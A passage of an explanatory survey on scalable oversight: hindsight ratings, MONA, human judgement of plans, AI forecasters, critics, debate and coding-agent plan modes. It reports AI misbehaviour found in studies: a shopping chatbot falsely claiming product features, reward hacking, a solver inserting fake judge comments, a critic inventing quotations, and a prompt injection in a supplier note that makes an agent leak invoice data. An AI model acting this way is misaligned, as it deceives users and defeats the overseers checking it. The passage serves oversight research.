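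The theory compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s stand for the facts after the conversation ends, such as the features of a television, and let z stand for what it has left in the person's mind. EU(s, z) is the benefit the person can expect from then on.

> foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the facts that the person believes likely
>
> hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the facts that a separate simulation considers likely

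A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic about the facts. It cannot raise the hindsight value this way, because the simulation does not include the conversation. The chatbot can still affect what the person does, but this raises the hindsight value only if the simulated consequences are better. This holds even if the simulation contains errors, as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot said.

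Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a longer period of hindsight helps. If the evaluator sees N further steps, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two options by at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this limit is 9 with no further steps, about 1.1 with 20 and less than 0.05 with 50. The result assumes that the evaluator correctly judges the consequences she sees.

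For the main experiment, the researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The shopper's true benefit was −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible benefit was 1.

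A larger language model played the shopper and gave the ratings. In one version it did this right after the conversation, and in the other after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. They then tested some of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who gave one rating before learning about the product and another afterwards.

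| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers: satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated shoppers: true benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: first rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the facts, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

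The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. People gave the two chatbots almost the same first rating, so a customer survey at the end of each chat would have shown little difference. Hindsight also helped with advice about restaurants and online courses. The true benefit for simulated shoppers was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model simulated the consequences itself instead of the larger model doing so.

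The shopping experiment does not show that evaluators have to wait for consequences. A television's resolution is already fixed when the chatbot describes it, so an evaluator with the product list could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought anything. Liang and colleagues gave evaluators hindsight and a missing fact at the same time, and their comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Some consequences, such as a supplier going bankrupt months later, cannot be looked up in advance.

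### Which failure each method addresses

Farquhar and colleagues, in their reply to Liang and colleagues, class this kind of flattery as single-step reward hacking, which they accept MONA cannot solve. They object to hindsight because it can bring back multi-step reward hacking, citing the loan agent that slanted its summaries for a frozen decision-maker. For future systems more capable than people, they expect it to be safer to keep foresight ratings and deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help.

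The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differed in what could be trusted. In the shops, the measure of benefit was correct and the evaluator's expectations were wrong, so seeing the consequences helped. In the loan environment, the researchers had deliberately biased the measure, so using the consequences taught the agent to discriminate.

| | Hindsight ratings | MONA |
|---|---|---|
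| Failure it addresses | An answer earns a high rating by creating false expectations | An early action sets up an undeserved reward at a later step |
| Remedy | Show the evaluator the consequences before she rates the answer | Keep later results out of the score for the earlier action |
| What it has to trust | The measure of the consequences | The overseer's judgement of each action |

The operations director could run into both failures in the same quarter. In March the system might tell her that the valve supplier is financially sound when it is not, and training on her approval would then reinforce the false statement, even under MONA. If she waited for the July figures, she might learn the truth, but the system would again have an incentive to make those figures look good. To avoid both failures, she would need information about the supplier in March from a source other than the system.

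## Studies of people who judge plans before they are carried out

The director can still be wrong about what the plan will do, even if everything the system tells her in March is true and she understands every line of the plan. She may know which two valve suppliers the plan drops but not foresee that the extra orders will bankrupt one of the remaining suppliers. That would be a failure of prediction, whereas being unable to say what the new ordering formula does would be a failure of comprehension. A clearer explanation could help her understand the formula, but it would help her much less in predicting what a supplier's bank will do in October.

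Three studies published in 2025 compared people's judgements of plans with the results of carrying them out. The plans were for trivia and maths questions, research projects, and errands such as paying a credit card bill. People were poor at judging the plans in all three studies, though each has weaknesses.

### Choosing the more helpful of two plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions. Language models from 2024 wrote two plans for every question, as lists of instructions that did not give away the answer. People read both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two at random, shown one step at a time. They had a calculator or a web search and a limit of three minutes. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow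 a plan.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good only because able people happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form:

> probability of a right answer at the first try = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

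Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and γ sets how much the gap between skill and difficulty matters. If γ is 1, a person with a skill of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly with a plan that has a β of 0, and a 50 per cent chance with one that has a β of 1. The full method also uses the time people took to reach right answers. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower β counts as more helpful.

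The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52 per cent of the maths pairs and 56 per cent of the trivia pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When GPT-4o was asked the same question, it chose the more helpful plan in 59 per cent of the maths pairs and 56 per cent of the trivia pairs. The best predictor was which trivia plan worked better when GPT-4o carried out both, but it was right only 63 per cent of the time.

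These figures may understate how well people predicted which plan was better. People carried out each plan only about seven times on average, so chance must sometimes have decided which of two similar plans counted as better, and that pulls every predictor's accuracy towards 50 per cent. Another result does not depend on which plan counted as better. Plans were assigned at random, and people who got the plan they had picked rarely differed clearly in accuracy or speed from those who got the one they had rejected. Either people could not tell which plan would suit them, or many of the pairs were too close for the choice to matter.

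Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. People preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over a plan to look for his major films. Five of those who followed the preferred plan typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. In another case, nobody could have learned which plan would work by reading them. The preferred plan relied on a single web search that failed when somebody tried it, while the rejected plan split the search in two and worked every time.

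Other mistakes came from habit. A maths question gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. Most people chose the plan that used season totals over the plan that worked out a single game. But only 30 per cent of those who used the season-totals plan got the right answer on their first try, compared with everyone who used the single-game plan.

The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts with the 25 least helpful plans, some by people and some by GPT-4o. Most failed because somebody carried out a correct step badly. A reviewer who only checked each step for errors would therefore have approved many of these plans. To foresee the failures, she would also have needed to predict what the person following the plan would do.

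### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts were not much better at judging plans in their own field. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used research ideas that specialists in language technology had already scored. Other specialists had written some of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the rest. The ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

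| Score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. The final difference in effectiveness is significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but each project had four or five reviews. When each idea is counted once, none of the final differences is significant.

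The individual scores give little evidence that reviewers can predict which human ideas will work, even though the averages for human ideas were steady. Among human ideas, the correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among AI ideas, it was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to score lower afterwards. With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Other researchers have tested experts' forecasts of research results more directly, as a benchmark for AI forecasters.

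Scores probably fell partly because of how reviewers had judged the proposals. Several scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" before saying that a successful version would deserve publication. After the work was done, almost all of them considered whether the method had beaten simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

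A more careful reader could have caught a few of the problems in advance. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six others proposed studies with human judges, but the people who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the main result.

### Editing an assistant's plans

A reviewer who can change a plan might do better than one who can only score it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant that planned and carried out six errands in a simulation. Some people could edit the plans, some could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023 that is far weaker than current ones.

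The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and asked people whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The ranges below cover the two groups in each condition.

| Errand | Plan as written | After editing | People who trusted the unedited plan | Correct results with nobody involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 79–89% | 78% |
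| Television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 6% |

People who could not edit the plans trusted the three flawed ones and the three good ones equally often, 87 per cent of the time on average, so their approval revealed almost nothing about a plan's quality. Editing improved the worst plan a little but made the good ones worse, so average quality fell slightly. One participant admitted mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

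The currency plan put both trades into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, and a button let people split a step in two, but only 10 to 13 per cent of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. This was a failure to notice a visible fault, which is different from failing to predict something the plan does not contain.

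The Japan plan had no faults, but the assistant usually went wrong later by picking an itinerary that did not match the request. Correctly judging the plan to be sound therefore did not predict a correct result. People who checked each action raised the success rate on this errand from 6 to about 23 per cent. Across all six errands, the share of correct results was 54 per cent with nobody involved, 47 per cent when people only edited plans, and 56 per cent when they edited plans and checked actions. He and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the groups, though people who took part in both stages found the work more demanding.

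### Understanding a plan and predicting its results

Understanding the plans was probably not the main difficulty, though none of the three teams tested it separately. The plans for questions and errands were short and in everyday language, and specialists judged the research ideas. The mistakes the researchers describe were mostly in predicting what would happen next, such as where a search would lead, whether a method would beat a simpler one, or which itinerary the assistant would choose.

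A reviewer who cannot follow a plan would also misunderstand parts of it, and there is no reason to expect her to predict its results any better. The studies therefore probably overstate how well advance review would work for such plans, but they understate it in other ways. Participants had minutes to judge each plan for an errand or a question, had no simulator and faced no serious loss if they were wrong. The operations director could spend a week on her plan, phone the suppliers and run the ordering formula a thousand times. Better AI systems will also write better plans, and a reviewer who approves everything does less damage when most plans are good.

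The results matter most where approval is used to train a system, as in MONA. If the overseer's judgement of which plans are useful is barely better than chance, the system will learn to produce whatever she happens to like. Balepur and colleagues found that people preferred shorter plans, though in the maths questions length had almost no bearing on which plan helped. Training on such approval might still prevent multi-step reward hacking, but it would teach the system to write short plans that look good.

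Balepur and colleagues recommend training on what happens when people use the plans. That works for trivia, where the answer is known and the planner cannot alter it, but neither condition is guaranteed for the director's July figures.

### Spotting a harmful proposal

A defender of advance review can reply that a reviewer can decide whether to allow a plan without predicting how useful it will be. A food inspector can find rats in a kitchen without knowing whether the restaurant will make money. If the director only has to block dangerous plans, it may not matter much that she cannot pick the best one.

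The most direct test of this is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 unpaid volunteers approved or refused actions proposed by an AI agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

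Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
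| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Even when the screen showed the least information, people approved harmless actions much more often than harmful ones. They distinguished the two better than people in He and colleagues' study distinguished good plans from flawed ones. Showing more information helped considerably. Adding the summary brought a further gain, but this could be due to chance. The gain also depends on the summary being correct, and the monitoring software that would supply it detected 89 per cent of violations in a separate test.

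These volunteers had an easier task than most overseers. They knew they were there to judge, half of the proposals they saw were harmful, and on the two fuller screens they could compare each action with a written rule. Harmful proposals may be much rarer in ordinary use. If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful and people judged them as these volunteers did with the summary, they would refuse about 142 harmless proposals of every 1,000 and miss the harmful one a quarter of the time.

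People notice far less when judging is not their main task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that approval alone does not show how carefully anyone reviewed a plan.

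Supervisors can also avoid harm by being cautious, even if they do not work out what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Supervisors with the same habit would also have stopped AlphaGo's move 37, which was unexpected but good.

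Deciding further in advance may not make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. In this group, 148 of the unrequested actions (about 60 per cent) went ahead, including 133 that people approved when the agent asked. A group that judged every action separately blocked 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions.

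The evidence on reviewing whole plans is more encouraging. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan. People were not correspondingly better at stepping in once such an action appeared, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from preventing these actions.

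The food inspector's advantage depends on what makes a plan dangerous. A reviewer with the right facts can recognise a plan to send forbidden data, because sending it breaks a written rule. If a plan would bankrupt a supplier without breaking any rule, the director can see the danger only by predicting it. Spotting such harms is as hard as judging usefulness, so the poor forecasts in the first three studies are reason to doubt her judgment of them too.

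People can also miss hidden faults when they wait for the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked programming work that an agent had finished. They were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

Asking reviewers a specific question may help them judge both plans and results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced people's reliance on faulty work the most and did not make the task more demanding, but participants rated the what-if question as more helpful. Looking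 for assumptions would at least prompt the director to ask whether the remaining valve suppliers can afford to fill the extra orders.

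## Experiments on AI help for reviewers

An AI system could help the director with that question by forecasting whether the suppliers will stay solvent, criticising the plan for ignoring their finances, or debating the plan with a second system while she judges. Researchers have tested all three kinds of help. They have tested forecasts mostly on machine-learning research, where an experiment may take only minutes or hours and produces a number to check the forecast against.

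### Forecasting which research idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI system could predict which of two research ideas would do better. Each pair of ideas came from a conference paper that compared them, and the idea that won on more of the paper's benchmarks counted as the better one. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

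The trained system picked the winner in 77 per cent of 1,585 test pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 per cent with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may be too harsh. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order, so guessing at random each time would have scored only 25 per cent.

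Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language technology and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority verdict was right for 48.9 per cent of the pairs, and the system was right for 64.4 per cent. The most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached 60 per cent. The system's lead over the majority verdict is seven pairs, so its size is uncertain, but the experts' poor score fits what Si and colleagues found when they compared reviewers' expectations with results. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

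The system predicts which of two plans will do better but does not explain why. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to about 48 per cent. Without an explanation, the system is less useful for advance review, because a director who is told only that plan A will beat plan B cannot check the claim or fix plan B.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports more success with a model that gives reasons. A small model, with eight billion parameters, scored 71.4 per cent when it explained its verdicts and 77.1 per cent when it gave only a verdict, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. On subjects outside language technology, the verdict-only model scored 45.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-5, though that test also included pairs with closer results.

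The explanations were not always useful. One version, which was rewarded for right answers in the required format, stopped giving reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each verdict. Another version sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for preferring an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates.

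### What an imperfect forecast is worth

A director choosing between plans also wants to know how much better one is than another. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked five AI models to predict numerical scores. AI models first proposed and made 288 changes to existing solutions for eight machine-learning tasks, such as predicting taxi fares, and 269 of the results were usable. The five models predicted each new score from the existing code, the idea and the exact edit.

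The measure of accuracy was R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and predicted the right direction of change for 82 per cent of the ideas. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and got the direction right 69 per cent of the time. Accuracy also depended on the task, with Opus 5.5 reaching an R² of 0.94 on the task of detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

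Bansal and colleagues give a formula for what such a forecast is worth to someone who can try only one idea:

> average gain from the top-ranked idea = √R² × average gain from the best idea

Both gains are measured from the average idea. The formula assumes that forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves. √R² is then the correlation between them, so an idea whose forecast is one standard deviation above average has an expected outcome √R² standard deviations above average. With an R² of 0.49, √R² is 0.7, and the expected gain from the top-ranked idea is 70 per cent of what a perfect forecaster would have achieved.

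Suppose the director has 16 plans whose savings have a standard deviation of £10,000. The best of the 16 will typically save about £17,700 more than the average plan. If she picks the plan that Opus 5.5 ranks highest, and it forecasts savings as well as it forecasts these experiments, she can expect 0.7 × £17,700, or about £12,400 above average. With Kimi K3, she can expect about £6,400 above average. But if the average plan loses £15,000, the plan that Opus ranks highest loses £2,600 on average, even though the best plan saves £2,700. She therefore cannot decide whether to approve a plan from its ranking alone. The formula also gives only averages, so it is little help in judging the risk of a rare disaster such as a bankruptcy.

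All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But a reviewer sees only the forecast, and Opus's optimistic forecasts were too high on average. Its R² of 0.49 and fitted slope of 0.61 imply that when it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the average improvement was about 0.8 (0.49 ÷ 0.61). A reviewer should therefore adjust its optimistic forecasts downward.

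The researchers asked that half of the ideas make the score worse but read like sincere proposals. This probably raised R², because outcomes varied more than they would have if every proposal were meant to help. But the researchers ran each idea only once, so luck in the runs would have lowered R². The intentionally bad ideas also give a mild test of whether a forecaster can recognise a bad proposal that sounds good. The test is mild because the models that wrote the ideas never learned from the forecasts, and they were not very good at writing harmful ideas. Depending on the model, between 15 and 27 per cent of the ideas meant to worsen the score improved it.

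### What records of earlier experiments add

Forecasters do much better when they can read how earlier proposals turned out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research settings, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. They measured how well a model's ranking of new ideas matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving the model records from the same setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, giving it records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

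In one setting, they compared 13 language models. The worst model with records ranked ideas better (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Giving one model much more time to reason, but no records, raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

To test how useful the rankings were in practice, Wang and colleagues also had the forecaster choose three of 16 ideas and calculated how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. Records from the same setting reduced this shortfall by 58 per cent on average, and records from other settings reduced it by 52 per cent.

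Past results can also mislead. A simple statistical method that looks up similar experiments predicted that a change to one model's training procedure would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The change did harm because this model already used a version of that procedure. A language model with no records of past experiments had predicted the loss almost exactly.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) used forecasts to decide which experiments an AI research agent should run. The agent's average benchmark score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the forecaster could run small pilot experiments before deciding. In both cases, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours without forecasts.

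Pilots and records both come from carrying out plans, so a forecaster that relies on them still depends partly on outcome scoring, applied to earlier or smaller plans where mistakes do less harm. This suits machine learning, where a laboratory can run another 300 experiments. But the director may have records of only two or three suppliers that went bankrupt, and she cannot run experiments to get more.

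### Critiques

The director can use a forecast to spot a plan that will go badly, but a critique can also show why. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 McAleese and colleagues extended the method to programs written by AI models. Their critic models also helped people find flaws, but sometimes reported problems that did not exist. A programmer can test a reported bug, but a reviewer who cannot follow a plan may be unable to tell whether a reported flaw is real.

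*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when a critique helps a judge that is weaker than the system it judges. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic running on the same strong model then agreed or disagreed and explained why, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers without a critique.

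The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. They scored the judges with a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a judge could not score well by approving everything. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. The director could do this with old plans whose results she already knows.

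Most of the gain came from catching bad answers. In the successful pairings, the judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Debates before people and AI judges

In the early experiments on debate, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent and that of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent. The judges improved partly because they heard passages of the story. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helped less in later studies where the judge could see everything from the start.

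*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, and each person chose between the statements before and after reading the exchange. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

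| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a very small model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The debate corrected more people than it misled, but it did not make them reliable. Their accuracy rose from below 50 per cent to 57.6 per cent, which is not clearly better than guessing in a group of about 90 people. Pooling votes helped, but letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but these were only about a quarter of the total.

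The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help them with. Chance could explain the decline for Claude Sonnet 4, but not the much larger one for Gemma.

Gemma's result suggests that a judge can be too weak to benefit from a debate. Elasky and colleagues summarise a broader 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared four kinds of oversight. Debate succeeded most often at any given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. A growing gap has opposite effects on a critic and a judge. Saunders and colleagues found that stronger models make better critics, but stronger models also produce work that is harder to criticise.

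Recchia and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that a system may recognise the right answer from patterns it cannot put into words, and find a wrong answer easier to defend. Training it to win debates would then teach it to give the wrong answer. AlphaGo, for example, might well have lost a debate about move 37, which it played in a game it won.

### Proposals trained to please a forecaster

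In most of these studies, the proposals did not come from a model trained to score well with the system that assessed them. Wen and colleagues found that their forecaster showed little bias towards ideas that were long, recent or labelled with a famous laboratory's name. They also tested 289 other possible biases suggested by a language model, and the forecaster was robust to 255 of them. These checks vary one known feature at a time, but training can exploit any feature that raises the forecast, including one that nobody has thought to check.

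If the forecaster overrates a certain kind of plan, a planner trained on the forecasts will learn to write that kind regularly, even if it was rare at first. This can happen without any deception.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a model to propose improvements to how small language models learn. Reinforcement learning would need scores for about 25,600 proposals, and testing them all could take more than a million hours of chip time and cost over $16 million. The researchers instead had a forecaster score the proposals, giving it the records of 100 real experiments. When they left those records unchanged, the forecaster eventually ranked new proposals worse than a random ordering would have.

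They fixed this by periodically pausing training to run some of the forecaster's highest-rated proposals and add the results to its records. The forecaster then overestimated less and kept most of its ability to rank proposals. Before training, the proposer's average suggestion made ordinary language models slightly worse. After training, the average gain from its suggestions on unseen tasks was more than twice that of GPT-6-sol, a much stronger model to begin with. However, 39 per cent of its suggestions for ordinary language models still made them worse.

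Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, used a similar method to train research agents, with real runs for about a tenth of the groups of solutions. They treat each forecast as the true score plus a bias, which is a consistent error, and noise, which averages out to zero. If B is the largest bias and σ the largest standard deviation of the noise, then after T steps of training:

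> shortfall from the best possible score ≤ ε(T) + a term proportional to B² + a term proportional to σ²

More training reduces ε(T), the error from unfinished learning, but not the bias term, which only a less biased forecaster can reduce. Halving B would cut the bias term to a quarter of its size.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues compare forecasts with real results and fit a curve that adjusts the forecasts to match. This corrects forecasts that are consistently too high. However, the curve never reverses the order of two forecasts, so it cannot put a good plan above a bad one that has a higher forecast. The method also gives real runs more weight when the forecasts prove inaccurate. Training was three to four times faster than with real runs alone, and the agents did at least as well.

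Both teams corrected their forecasters with a small amount of outcome scoring, which works only if the outcomes can be trusted. Lin and colleagues measured how well a newly trained model predicted text, a result the proposer had no obvious way to falsify. But the director's planning system might be able to alter the July figures, and a forecaster corrected with altered figures would learn to favour plans that falsify records.

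### Answers trained to please a judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic can protect a judge from being fooled during training. The researchers trained a model to solve hard maths problems and rewarded it whenever the judge, a weaker model, marked its answer correct. The judge did not have the right answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when the solver began to fool the judge.

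Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and in nearly all later. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution, and trained it alongside the solver. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a solver trained on the right answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn during training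 gave no benefit.

The critic also learned tricks. It was instructed to accept correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything. In early experiments with no word limit, it wrote so much that the judge sided with it on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. This suggests that a single critique may not always be enough when the critic is trained to win.

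In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions accurately. A critic that can recognise a bad plan may still fail to convince the director.

Arguments can also persuade people for reasons unrelated to the facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters accuse different suspects in detective stories with known solutions. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, faulty logic, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression. They kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none toward the other side, then showed each of 369 people one debate.

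The rewriting moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. It could help a side whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent person. The study was too small to show which techniques worked. Nobody trained these debaters on people's verdicts, and a system trained that way might find stronger techniques. Even with the techniques in this study, training on the verdicts would reward debaters for jargon and padding as well as for being right.

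## Plan approval in coding agents and other working products

Many software developers already review AI-written plans as part of their daily work. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are coding agents, which can read, edit and run a program on a developer's behalf, and each has a plan mode that separates proposing a change from making it. *Waypoint* describes the usual sequence:

1. The developer says what she wants changed.
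2. The agent explores the program without editing it. It reads related files, looks for other code that depends on them, and may run commands to trace how data moves through the program.
3. It writes a plan that sets out which files it will change and how.
4. The developer approves the plan, asks for a revision or, in some tools, edits the text herself.
5. Once she approves, the agent carries out the plan.

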